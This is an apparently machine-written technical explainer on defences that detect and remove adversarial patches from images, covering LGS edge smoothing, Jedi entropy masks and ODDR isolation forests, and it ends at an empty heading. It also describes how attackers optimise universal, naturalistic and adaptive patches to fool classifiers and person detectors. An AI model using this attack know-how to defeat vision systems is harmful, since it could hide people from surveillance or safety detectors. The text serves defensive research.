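# Detecting and Removing Adversarial Patches with Outlier Detection and Dimensionality Reduction

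## Adversarial patches and defences that clean the image first

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker can set freely and has tuned to make a computer-vision model err. It may be a square pasted into an image file or a printed sticker that a camera films with the rest of the scene. Some patches make an image classifier (which gives a whole picture one label) classify a picture of a banana as a toaster. Others make an object detector (which draws labelled boxes around the things in a picture) miss a person in plain view.

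A defender can retrain the model to withstand patches, or leave it unchanged and clean the image first. One family of cleaning defences treats the patch as a statistical outlier, a region that does not fit with the rest of the image, and compresses or overwrites it. *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea most literally, combining outlier detection with dimensionality reduction, which simplifies data by keeping only its largest components.

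### How a patch differs from a small perturbation

Most early adversarial examples changed every pixel a little. The attacker started with an image x and searched for an image x̂ that the model would mislabel, changing each pixel value by at most a small amount ε (the L∞ limit). A person sees no difference between x and x̂. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) describes how this noise loses its effect when the camera angle, rotation or lighting changes. The method also requires the attacker to alter the whole image.

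With a patch the attacker accepts the opposite restriction. The pixels may take any value, but only inside a small area. Write M for a mask that equals 1 inside that area and 0 everywhere else, and P for the patch. The patched image is then

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·P

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The first term deletes the original picture under the patch and the second fills the hole. This matters for the defender later on, because nothing of the original survives there. A defence can take away the patch's effect, but it can only guess at what the patch covered.

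Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) argue in *Adversarial Patch* that a patch can be a threat even though anyone looking at the picture can see it, because many systems run without a human checking each input, and a person who does notice the sticker may take it for art.

A patch fitted to one picture is fragile. When Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, optimised a patch for a single image and a single position, moving it by one pixel was enough to bring the correct label back. An attacker who wants a universal patch, one that works on many images, therefore maximises an average:

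P* = arg max over P of E[ L(f(x′), y) ]

Here f is the model, y the correct answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The expectation E is taken over images, patch positions and transformations such as rotation and scaling, so M and the pasted copy of P change with each draw. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the log-probability of that label replaces the loss. More recently, *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same pasting rule and the same kind of expectation to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

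### From the toaster sticker to natural-looking patches

Brown and colleagues used gradient descent to solve that maximisation for their 2017 patch. At each training step, the attacker pastes the current patch onto a random image at a random position, size and rotation, and runs the result through the classifier. The attacker then uses gradient descent to adjust the patch's pixels slightly so that "toaster" becomes more probable, leaving the classifier unchanged. Because the background, position, size and angle keep changing, the patch cannot come to depend on a particular combination or on any one of them.

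Brown and colleagues trained one version of the patch jointly on five classifiers built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on the same five. They trained another version on four of the classifiers and tested it on the fifth. They measured success at a range of patch sizes, using 400 test images for each size and placing the patch at random positions. A plain picture of a toaster, used as a control, did much worse than the optimised patches, so the effect does not come from adding a toaster to the scene alone. In the physical demonstration, the classifier VGG16 classified a tabletop photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed sticker was on the table.

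This generality requires a large patch. Karmon and colleagues estimate that the Google patch must cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of conditions, even when the attacker knows the model, and that a disguised version must cover about 35%. Their own patch, LaVAN (Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise), covers only about 2% of the image (42×42 pixels in a 299×299 image) and sits away from the main object. With its pixels restricted to valid image values, it produced the attacker's chosen label in 74.1% of trials on unseen images.

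*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) introduces AdvYOLO, which moves the attack to detectors. A person holds a 40 cm square of cardboard whose pattern is optimised to lower YOLOv2's score for the presence of an object. This reduced the detector's recall, the share of people it finds, from 100% to 26.46%, while a square of random noise reduced it only to 87.14%.

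In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) disguise patches by searching the images that a pretrained generator can produce, so that the patch looks like, for example, a dog instead of a garish smear. The disguised patch is less effective than the AdvYOLO patch: YOLOv2's average precision was 12.06% with the disguised patch, 2.13% with AdvYOLO and 72.66% with a plain grey square. Attackers now also make naturalistic patches with diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026).

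### Locate, mask, neutralise

Most cleaning defences follow the same sequence. The defence first divides the image into regions and scores how suspicious each one is. The score may come from the pixels (how sharp the edges are, how disordered the texture is) or from the activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes. The defence then selects the highest-scoring regions, usually joins neighbouring ones, and turns them into a mask, the set of pixels it treats as patch. It neutralises the masked pixels by smoothing them, replacing them with their average colour, compressing them, or having a generative model paint in something plausible. The cleaned image then goes to the original model, which is left unchanged.

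Defences that clean the image first require no retraining, and the same front end can serve several models. Chattopadhyay and colleagues run theirs ahead of classifiers, person detectors and models that estimate depth from a single photograph. But a mask that misses half the patch may leave enough of it to fool the model, and a mask on the wrong region damages a picture that had nothing wrong with it. Even a perfect mask leaves the model with less information about the masked region.

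Outlier scoring is only one way to do the first step. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven defences, including networks trained to recognise patches, generative models that have learned what clean images look like, and rules based on prior knowledge of patches. It also covers certified defences, which come with a proof that, under strict assumptions such as a maximum patch size and number, no patch can change the output on a given image. The outlier methods offer no such proof, so their success depends on whether patches actually stand out.

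### Why a patch might be an outlier

Adversarial patches may stand out from the rest of the image because of what they have to do. A LaVAN patch has 2% of the pixels and must outweigh the other 98%. Ordinary image content in so small an area rarely determines the label, so the patch presumably needs either an unusually detailed texture or unusually strong activations inside the network. Brown and colleagues offered a similar explanation, that a classifier which must give one label to an image of several objects has to learn which is most salient, and the patch works by being far more salient than any real object. Chattopadhyay and colleagues build on a related claim about pixels, that pieces of a patch, naturalistic or not, deviate from the distribution of the rest of the image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats that claim as an observation.

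The idea that the patch dominates the classifier's decision is better treated as a hypothesis, because the early evidence on salience points the other way. Karmon and colleagues took 2,800 patched images and altered each one, using gradient steps over the whole image, until the classifier no longer made the error. If the patch dominated the decision, the largest changes should have fallen on it. But the most heavily altered 42×42 window overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases when they added up the changes within each window, and in under 1% when they looked for the largest single change. In one image, a sports car had been misclassified as an iPod, and the gradient steps corrected this by strengthening the front of the car while barely changing the patch.

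This counts against salience as Brown and colleagues described it, and against any defence that looks for patches by working out which pixels to change. It is weaker evidence against looking for outliers in the activations, because a patch could set off a very large response in the network even if the easiest repair was still to reinforce the car. Some newer evidence suggests that patches do leave a visible trace there. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compared a robot model's visual features before and after an attack and found strong robot-like features at the patch's location, though this covers only one type of model and one type of attack. Such a model normally encounters robot-like features in its camera images, so the patch may stand out more by the location and strength of its features than by their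 kind.

The argument from texture also has weaknesses. Thys and colleagues trained AdvYOLO with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth colour transitions, and Hu and colleagues search only among the outputs of an image generator. Both methods make the patch's texture more ordinary, yet the patches still work. The argument from dominance fits classifiers better than detectors, because a patch that hides a person only has to suppress the boxes around that person, which is easier than relabelling a whole scene. Experiments can still test the remaining claim that pieces of a patch score as more unusual than the rest of the picture, for many kinds of patch, including those designed to look normal.

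### Measuring attack and defence

Suppose a defender has 1,000 test photographs, a classifier, and a patch aimed at the label "toaster". The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Patch present | Defence running | Correct labels | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | no | no | 800 | 80% |
| Defended clean accuracy | no | yes | 780 | 78% |
| Adversarial accuracy | yes | no | 200 | 20% |
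| Robust accuracy | yes | yes | 700 | 70% |

The defence lowers accuracy by two percentage points on images without a patch and restores 50 of the 60 points lost to the attack. The 70% robust accuracy applies only to this patch. A larger patch, or one made by a different method, would give a different figure, so robust accuracy means very little unless the attack is named.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the intended error. If the classifier labels 650 of 1,000 undefended patched images "toaster", the rate is 65%. If the defence reduces that number to 40, the rate falls to 4%, but 300 of the 1,000 labels may still be wrong. If the attacker wanted any error, all 300 would count as successes and the rate would be 30%, although the classifier would have mislabelled some of those images without a patch.

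Detectors need a different measure because they output boxes with confidence scores. Average precision (AP) summarises what fraction of the boxes are right as the detector finds more of the objects. AP@0.5 counts a box as right if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%. Suppose the photographs contain four people, and the detector's boxes, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right. Precision is 1/1 when the detector finds the first person, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It never finds the fourth, so precision there counts as zero. In the simplest version of AP, the score is the average of these four numbers, 69%. Thys and colleagues, and later Hu and colleagues, treat the detector's own output on clean images as the correct answer, so their clean score is always 100%, even if the detector makes mistakes on those images.

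Mask overlap measures how accurately the defence located the patch. It is the number of pixels that the mask and the patch share, divided by the number that either of them covers. If the patch has 2,500 pixels, the mask has 3,000, and they share 2,000, the overlap is 2,000 / 3,500, or 57%. Overlap is useful as a diagnostic but is a poor substitute for the attack success rate. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the defence with the most accurate masks did not have the lowest attack success rate.

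### What the attacker knows

All these measures depend on how much the attacker knew when making the patch. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. The Google patch and LaVAN both assume this access, as *PatchCleanser* (2021) notes. A black-box attacker lacks it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of natural-looking patches against robots, the black-box attacker can only submit camera images and instructions and observe the resulting actions. Lu and colleagues instead optimise their patch on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the real target.

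Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the white-box setting the strongest assumption. That holds for knowledge of the model, but an attacker may also know about the defence. An adaptive attack targets both. If D is the cleaning step, a white-box attacker who does not know about D looks for a patch that makes f(x′) wrong, while an adaptive attacker looks for one that makes f(D(x′)) wrong. A patch made without considering D was not trained to resist detection or removal, so it may happen to be easy to find and erase. Robust accuracy against such a patch will therefore tend to overstate the accuracy the defence would maintain against an adaptive attacker who searches well.

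## Finding patches by edges and entropy

The simplest way to find a patch is to compute one number for each region of the image and flag regions where it is too high. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli measure how sharp the edges are. Jedi, a defence from 2023, measures entropy, which is high when a region contains many different pixel values in similar amounts. Neither defence requires information about the model it protects, but both make the same error of flagging ordinary scenery as a patch.

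### How LGS suppresses sharp edges

Naseer and colleagues observed that LaVAN and the Google patch both pack fine, high-contrast detail into one spot. Their method, LGS for short, finds this detail with the image gradient, the rate at which brightness changes from one pixel to the next. (This is a different gradient from the one an attacker follows when tuning a patch.) If a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions, the size of the gradient at a pixel is

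‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

This is close to zero in a blue sky and large along the edge of a roof. LGS rescales it so that the smallest value in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

g = (‖∇x‖ − min) / (max − min)

The minimum and maximum come from the same picture, so g measures a pixel only relative to the others in that picture. This means that even a photograph of fog has some pixel with g = 1.

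Darkening every pixel in proportion to g would also damage the outlines that the classifier relies on, and Naseer and colleagues report that it lowers accuracy on clean images. LGS therefore cuts the map of g into overlapping windows of 15×15 pixels, keeps the values of g in windows where they average more than 0.1, and sets the rest to zero. This protects isolated outlines but not dense texture. A window has 225 pixels, so a single line one pixel wide, with g = 1 along its whole length, gives an average of 15/225, or 0.07, and LGS leaves it alone. Two such lines give 0.13, and LGS treats the window as suspicious.

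The cleaned image is then

T(x) = x·(1 − λg)

where λ sets the strength of the smoothing and LGS caps λg at 1. With λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its value. Any pixel with g above about 0.43 drops to zero, which is black on a scale from 0 to 1. So LGS does less smoothing than its name suggests. It darkens the sharp pixels in a suspicious window and leaves the flat ones between them almost as they were.

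### What LGS achieved in 2018

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS as a preprocessing step for the Inception v3 classifier on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they optimised a separate LaVAN patch for up to 1,000 steps, with full knowledge of the classifier but without taking LGS into account. They placed each patch at a random location near the image border and optimised it to make the classifier predict a random wrong label. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

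| Processing before the classifier | No patch | 42×42 patch (2% of image) | 52×52 patch (3%) | 60×60 patch (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61 | 11.00 | 2.79 | 0.78 |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.05 | 70.90 | 69.84 | 69.37 |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.72 | 67.68 | 64.13 | 55.67 |
| Median filter, window of 3 | 70.59 | 63.90 | 62.15 | 59.81 |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.04 | 45.00 | 33.72 | 22.04 |

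With LGS at λ = 2.3, accuracy is only 0.15 points lower on images with the smallest patch than on clean images, so almost all of the remaining loss comes from the defence rather than the attack. A smaller λ does less harm to clean images but leaves more of a large patch intact. The median filter (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) and JPEG compression process the whole image. They lower clean accuracy about as much as LGS at λ = 2.3 and recover less accuracy under attack, so finding the suspicious region first evidently helps.

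The patches' position near the border helped LGS. Patches there rarely cover the main object, so LGS can black them out without removing anything the classifier needs.

Naseer and colleagues also tested the Google patch at 95×95 pixels, about 10% of the image. At that size a randomly placed patch would often hide the object, so they prepared 1,000 images that the classifier labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence. Accuracy without a defence was therefore 0%. LGS raised it to 90.5%, the median filter to 49.1% and JPEG compression to 45%. The undefended classifier scores only 75.61% on clean images, so these 1,000 images were presumably easier than average, and 90.5% is not an estimate of accuracy on ImageNet as a whole.

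### Measuring disorder with entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, replaced edge strength with Shannon entropy. For a window of the image this is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the window's pixels that have grey level i. If every pixel has the same grey level, the only p is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy is 0 bits. Now take a 16×16 window in which each of the 256 possible grey levels occurs exactly once. Every p is 1/256 and every logarithm is −8, so the sum has 256 terms of 8/256 each, and the entropy is 8 bits. No window can score higher with 256 levels. A window that is half black and half white scores 1 bit.

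The formula counts grey levels and ignores where they appear. A chequerboard of small black and white squares scores 1 bit, while a smooth fade through all 256 levels scores 8. LGS would rank them the other way round, because the chequerboard is full of sharp edges and the fade has none. The two defences can therefore give different results for the same region.

Tarchoun and colleagues expected patches to have high entropy because a universal patch has to pack a lot of information into few pixels. Natural scenes are more predictable, since neighbouring parts usually belong to the same surface. To check this, they cut 50×50 pixel squares from two collections of ordinary images, and from patches they had made or taken from other papers. The average entropy of the patches was at least about 30% higher than that of the ordinary images. The two distributions overlapped slightly because natural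 scenes vary widely.

Tarchoun and colleagues also tracked the entropy of a patch while they optimised it with Brown and colleagues' method. The patch started as a uniform colour, so its entropy could only go up, but it quickly passed the average for natural images and came close to that of random noise. This fits the idea that strong patches need high entropy but doesn't prove it, because adjusting thousands of pixels independently might produce disorder whether or not the attack depends on it. Tarchoun and colleagues say that the link still needs a theoretical analysis.

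### How Jedi builds a mask and fills it

Jedi slides a window across the image and records the entropy at each position, which gives a heat map. It then keeps only the positions above a threshold:

thr = μ + (w_tolerance + w_image)·σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of local entropy in known clean images from the same dataset or application. The defender chooses w_tolerance by trial, according to how much risk is acceptable. A lower value catches more patches but raises more false alarms. The other weight, w_image, adjusts the threshold to the entropy of each image. As an invented example, let μ be 5 bits, σ be 1 bit and w_tolerance be 0.5. If w_image is 0 for a plain indoor scene, the threshold is 5.5 bits. If it is 0.6 for a detailed street scene, the threshold rises to 6.1 bits, and the mask covers less of the street.

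Tarchoun and colleagues tried fixed thresholds between 5.00 and 6.12 bits, concluded that no single value suits every image, and added the adjustment. The adjusted threshold still depends on representative clean images. If a defender measures μ and σ in an office and then points the camera at a forest, the baseline will be wrong.

The surviving positions usually cover the patch with gaps and include some ordinary edges elsewhere. Jedi first deletes the small scattered groups, because natural high-entropy areas mostly follow edges and tend to be scattered. An autoencoder then fills in what is left. This small neural network, with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, learns to rebuild a full pattern from an incomplete one. It takes the thresholded heat map as input and outputs a mask. Tarchoun and colleagues trained it on simulated attacks, using masks in the positions, sizes and shapes they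 considered most likely. The autoencoder is the only part of Jedi that learns from examples of patches, and it might work less well on a long strip or an irregular shape than on the shapes it trained on.

Finally, Jedi fills the mask by inpainting. It starts at the boundary and works inwards, replacing each masked pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels from outside the mask. The weights depend on the direction of the local structure, so a line running into the masked area tends to continue across it. The result only has to look ordinary enough to stop disrupting the model, even if it doesn't match the hidden scene. Even that may be unnecessary, since Zheng and colleagues later found that filling the mask with black generally works.

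### What Jedi achieved in 2023

Tarchoun and colleagues tested Jedi on two classification tasks, using ResNet-50 and the Google patch, and on two person-detection tasks, using a YOLO detector and the AdvYOLO patch. ImageNet and Pascal VOC 07 contain everyday photographs. The CASIA images come from a controlled indoor setting, and the INRIA images show people outdoors against busy backgrounds. The first two rows of the table give accuracy and the last two give average precision, in percent. The last column gives the number of points Jedi restored divided by the number the patch removed.

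| Dataset | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, with Jedi | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.10 | 39.26 | 64.34 | 72% |
| Pascal VOC 07 | 72.17 | 26.94 | 66.40 | 87% |
| CASIA | 91.47 | 39.60 | 88.21 | 94% |
| INRIA | 53.22 | 12.17 | 28.03 | 39% |

Jedi nearly cancels the attack on CASIA but recovers well under half of the lost performance on INRIA. The attack and detector are the same in both cases, so INRIA's busy outdoor backgrounds are a likely cause of the difference, although its images were harder for the detector even without a patch. These figures are hard to compare with the 2018 figures for LGS because the classifier is different and Tarchoun and colleagues report their tests at different patch sizes in a supplement.

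A patch counted as detected if Jedi's mask and the patch overlapped by more than 50%. Jedi detected 87.20% of LaVAN patches on ImageNet, 90.71% of Google patches on Pascal VOC 07 and 93.49% of AdvYOLO patches on CASIA, but only 38.80% of the naturalistic patches of Hu and colleagues on INRIA. The paper's headline average detection rate of 90% matches the average of the first three results. Including INRIA would lower it to about 78%.

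In the same test, LGS detected 73.11% of those naturalistic patches, almost twice Jedi's rate. Yet Tarchoun and colleagues report that naturalistic patches weakened LGS considerably, while Jedi still recovered up to 76% of the predictions that such patches had spoiled. This may be because LGS darkens only the sharp pixels of the patches it finds, which leaves a naturalistic patch enough smooth colour to keep working. Jedi's inpainting replaces everything under the mask, so even an incomplete mask may remove enough of the patch. On the other three datasets, LGS detected between 34% and 57% of the patches, and Jedi repaired more predictions than LGS. Zheng and colleagues (2025) later found that LGS did better than Jedi on average when protecting person detectors.

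Jedi also compares well with PatchCleanser, a certified defence. On ImageNet, Tarchoun and colleagues measured 64.36% robust accuracy for Jedi and 64.00% for PatchCleanser in its finer setting, and PatchCleanser took about ten times as long. The extra computation lets PatchCleanser prove that its predictions for some of the images are robust to patch attacks.

### Leaves, lettering and the cost of a false alarm

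Both defences can treat a sunlit hedge as a patch. Its leaves catch the light at different angles and the gaps between them are dark, so a small window contains many grey levels (high entropy) and many sharp boundaries (high gradient). Jedi's filter for scattered groups is of limited help because foliage, like a patch, fills a solid area.

Printed text is more of a problem for LGS. Each stroke of a letter has two sharp edges, and a 15×15 window over small print contains several strokes, so its average gradient easily exceeds 0.1. Clean black text on white paper has low entropy, only 0.72 bits if 20% of the pixels are ink. In a photograph of the page, blur, shadows and paper grain raise the entropy by adding intermediate greys, and a colourful poster or magazine cover may well have entropy in the same range as a patch.

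LGS can also damage clean images because of how it rescales the gradient. A high-contrast patch usually contains the sharpest edges in the picture, so it sets the maximum and lowers g everywhere else, which protects the scenery. Without a patch, the sharpest natural texture sets the maximum and can lose its detail.

The harm from a false alarm depends on where it falls. If Jedi paints over a hedge behind a pedestrian, it removes nothing the detector needs. If it paints over the pedestrian's patterned coat, or LGS blacks out a leopard's coat, the defense damages the object itself. At λ = 2.3, LGS lowered clean accuracy from 75.61% to 71.05%, or 2,280 fewer correct labels per 50,000 images.

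That matters because most images a deployed system processes contain no patch. LGS lowers accuracy by 4.56 points on clean images and raises it by 59.9 points on images with a 42×42 patch, so overall accuracy rises only if more than about 7% of images carry such a patch. With λ = 1.5, the break-even point is about 5%. A defender may still accept the loss when attacks are rarer, since an error an attacker chose can do far more harm than a random one.

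The main results for Jedi don't allow a similar calculation, because Tarchoun and colleagues give clean accuracy only for the undefended models. They do report "lost predictions", the share of correct predictions that the defence spoils when the patch had failed to fool the model, which was 2.77% on ImageNet. But those images all contain a patch, so the figure doesn't measure how Jedi affects clean images. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) present a detector that uses edge detection to look for high-entropy regions. Its masks overlapped the true patches by over 88%, but this too was measured only on samples that contained patches.

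Adjusting the threshold to miss fewer patches causes more false alarms. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) examined this trade-off in *SpaNN* with 3,334 ImageNet images, each in a clean version and in versions with one, two and four patches. For every image, they counted the windows whose entropy reached a given fraction of the highest entropy in that image. The counts for clean and patched images differed clearly at some fractions and overlapped at others, so a detector with a single threshold works only if the defender happens to choose a good one. They argue that the best threshold changes with the dataset, the model and the attack, and that an attacker can tune a patch to look normal at whatever threshold the defender has fixed. Zheng and colleagues found such tuning easier against LGS than against Jedi.

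In a follow-up, *An information-theoretic perspective of physical adversarial patches* (2024), Tarchoun and colleagues examined the images on which Jedi and related defences fail. Many of the failures the defences shared involved high entropy. A revised version, Adaptive Jedi, handles images with unusual entropy differently and improved performance by up to 9% on difficult images.

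## Finding outlying image fragments with isolation forests

LGS looks for sharp edges and Jedi for a wide mix of grey levels, both chosen in advance as signs of a patch. ODDR instead cuts the image into small windows, compares their raw pixel values, and treats the windows that are easiest to separate from the rest as possible pieces of a patch. It finds these windows with an isolation forest, an ensemble of random decision trees. Liu, Ting and Zhou proposed the method in *Isolation Forest* (2008) as a general way to find anomalies in data.

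ODDR fits a new forest to every image, so the defender needs neither examples of patches nor the clean reference images that Jedi uses to set its threshold. The drawback is that ODDR compares each fragment only with the rest of the same image, and even an image without a patch has some fragment that differs most from the others.

### Cutting the image into fragments

Chattopadhyay and colleagues slide a 20×20 pixel window across the image in steps of 10 pixels, so each fragment shares half its area with the next. An image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, yields 21 × 21 = 441 fragments. The last window in each direction ends at pixel 220, so the fragments miss a four-pixel strip along the right and bottom edges unless the defender pads the image.

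ODDR then flattens each fragment into a list of 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. From here on, it compares fragments position by position, which is a crude way to compare textures. If one window covers black and white stripes and another covers the same stripes shifted by one stripe's width, the two lists have opposite values at every position, although a person would call the textures identical.

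A project page for the ICCV 2025 paper by Chattopadhyay and colleagues describes a different method from the published one. The method on the page extracts a network's intermediate feature maps, looks for abnormal activations and passes the corrected features to the classifier. The published algorithm takes an image and returns an image, and the abstract in the official conference record also refers to dividing "image samples" into segments. The difference matters because editing feature maps requires access to the inside of each model, while the published method can run in front of any model. The confusion may come from the abstract's term "input features", which means pixel values in the algorithm.

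### How an isolation tree separates fragments

To build one tree, ODDR draws 30% of the fragments at random, or 132 of the 441. It picks one of the 1,200 positions at random, for example the red value of the pixel in row 3, column 7, and a random threshold between the sampled fragments' smallest and largest values at that position. Fragments below the threshold go to the left and the others to the right. ODDR keeps splitting each group in the same way, with a new random position and threshold, until the group contains a single fragment, all its fragments are identical, or the tree reaches its maximum height. The maximum height is log₂ of the sample size, rounded up, which is 8 for 132 fragments.

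Suppose five fragments have the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50 at the chosen position. A random threshold between 10 and 50 has a 92.5% chance (37/40) of falling between 13 and 50, which isolates the last fragment in a single cut. The fragment with value 11 has neighbours on both sides, so it needs at least two cuts. Isolating an unusual fragment therefore usually takes fewer cuts than isolating an ordinary one.

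After building the trees, ODDR passes all 441 fragments through each one and counts the cuts along each path. This works if anomalies are few and different, two assumptions Chattopadhyay and colleagues take from the original method. A small patch usually covers few fragments. Whether those fragments differ from the rest depends on their pixel values, and a patch with saturated colours next to each other will have extreme values at many positions.

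Isolation forests should produce different false alarms from LGS and Jedi. The interior of a plain white sign in a dark street has almost no edges or entropy, so LGS and Jedi would both ignore it. An isolation forest would separate it quickly because its values are far from those of nearly every other fragment. An equally white sky that fills half the picture would not be flagged, since its fragments resemble one another and take many cuts to separate.

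Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the number of trees as 500 when describing their experiments, but as 100 when discussing tuning. Weka's off-the-shelf `IsolationForest` class defaults to 100 trees and 256 data points per tree, which is about twice as many points as ODDR draws from an image of this size. The random error in a fragment's average path length shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of trees, so going from 100 to 500 trees cuts it by a little more than half.

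The number of trees also limits how much of a fragment the forest can examine. A fragment passes at most 8 cuts in a tree, and each cut tests one of its 1,200 values. A forest of 100 trees therefore makes at most 800 tests, so at least a third of the values do not affect the fragment's score. With 500 trees, the limit rises to 4,000 tests. Liu and colleagues report that isolation forests work well on high-dimensional data with many irrelevant attributes. A fragment that lies entirely inside a patch should be easy to detect anyway, because it may differ from the scenery at most positions. A fragment that overlaps the patch by a five-pixel strip is harder to detect, because only a quarter of its values come from the patch.

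### Turning path lengths into scores

The number of cuts means little until one knows how many cuts an ordinary point needs. A random isolation tree has the same structure as a binary search tree, a standard way of storing sorted data, and the average number of steps for an unsuccessful search in such a tree with n entries is

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here H(m) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, not entropy, and is close to ln(m) + 0.5772. Two points always need one cut, which matches c(2) = 2 − 1 = 1. With three points, the first cut isolates one and a second separates the other two, so the average number of cuts needed to isolate a point is (1 + 2 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.67, which matches c(3).

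If E[h] is a fragment's average path length over all the trees, its anomaly score is

score = 2^(−E[h]/c(n))

A fragment with an average path scores 0.5. The score approaches 1 as the path gets shorter, and 0 as it gets longer.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues define n as the number of samples in the dataset, which for one image would mean all 441 fragments. But each tree contains only 132 fragments, and its path lengths depend on those 132. The table gives the score for both n = 441 and n = 132.

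| Average number of cuts | Score with n = 132, c = 8.9 | Score with n = 441, c = 11.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 8.9 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 11.3 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The sample size is the sensible choice, because otherwise an ordinary fragment scores 0.58 and looks slightly suspicious. The choice doesn't affect ODDR, which only ranks the fragments, because dividing every path length by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

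The maximum height causes a similar problem. A tree stops after 8 cuts even if several fragments are still together. Isolation forests usually correct for this by adding c(m), an estimate of the missing cuts, to the path length of every fragment in a final group of m. ODDR's algorithm stores the size of each final group, which the correction requires, but defines path length as only the number of steps taken. Without the correction, no path could be longer than 8 and no score lower than 0.54. Anyone reimplementing the method has to settle both points before reading the scores as absolute values.

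### A fixed share of every image

Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain that if most scores are around 0.5, the data probably contains few outliers. A defence could therefore leave such an image alone, but ODDR sorts the scores and flags a fixed share of the fragments regardless of their absolute scores. The defender sets this share through a "confidence" value. At a confidence of 0.85, ODDR flags the top 15%, or 66 of 441 fragments.

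A 38×38 patch, the smallest in the ODDR experiments, is too small to account for all 66 flagged fragments. If it is away from the image border, it touches five or six window positions in each direction, depending on how it lines up with the grid, or 25 to 36 fragments in total. Only one to four of these lie entirely inside the patch. Even if every fragment that touches the patch ranked above all the others, at least 30 of the flagged fragments would be clean.

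| Confidence | Fragments flagged | Clean fragments flagged, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 88 | 52 |
| 0.85 | 66 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 22 | 0 |

On an image without a patch, every flagged fragment is a false alarm. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used values between 0.80 and 0.85 for their main experiments and explored values up to 0.95.

The quota of flagged fragments is too small for large patches. A 100×100-pixel patch touches at least 121 fragments, more than a quarter of the total. At a confidence of 0.85, ODDR can flag only about half of the fragments the patch touches, and the assumption that anomalies are few becomes doubtful. Patch fragments that resemble one another are also harder to isolate, because the trees need extra cuts to separate them.

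### From flagged fragments to a mask

ODDR then joins overlapping flagged fragments into clusters and discards clusters below a minimum size of 20 to 30 fragments. This filter is the only part of the algorithm that can leave a clean image untouched, which happens if the 66 most unusual fragments are spread over many small groups.

In natural pictures, outlying fragments often cluster, because neighbouring fragments share half their pixels and an unusual object covers several of them at once. A block of 5×5 fragments spans only 60×60 pixels, about 7% of the image, so one bright object of that size in a dark scene can pass the filter. The rule as described requires only overlap, with no condition on shape, so a single row of 21 flagged fragments along a horizon would meet a minimum of 20.

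The filter can also reject a real patch. A 38×38 patch in a corner of the image touches only 16 fragments, so it can reach the minimum only if clean fragments next to it are also flagged. If the minimum is 30, the same is true of a patch away from the edges that touches only 25 fragments.

These settings depend on one another and on the size of the image. At a confidence of 0.95 the forest flags 22 fragments, so no cluster can reach a minimum of 30 and the defence does nothing. The ranges that Chattopadhyay and colleagues list also allow 40-pixel windows with a stride of 20. On a 224×224 image those settings give 100 fragments, and at a confidence of 0.85 the forest flags 15 of them, again too few for any cluster to qualify.

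For each surviving cluster, ODDR finds the fragment with the highest score and centres a square mask on that fragment's middle pixel. The defender chooses a side length between 5 and 50 pixels. The rest of the cluster doesn't affect the mask's position, so the position is sensitive to a single score. For example, a 50-pixel mask covers all of a 38×38 patch if the top fragment lies in the middle of the patch. If the fragment's middle pixel is at a corner of the patch, the mask reaches only 25 of the 38 pixels in each direction and covers 43% of the patch.

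Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that the mask contains all or most of the patch, because it comes from the region where the outliers cluster. This is likely for small patches but impossible for large ones, since a 50×50 mask can cover at most a quarter of a 100×100 patch. A wrong mask need not do much harm, because ODDR compresses the masked pixels with singular value decomposition instead of erasing them. That may be why the defence lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by only 1.0 to 1.4 points, even though its detector flags part of every picture.

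### Density clustering in Anomaly Unveiled

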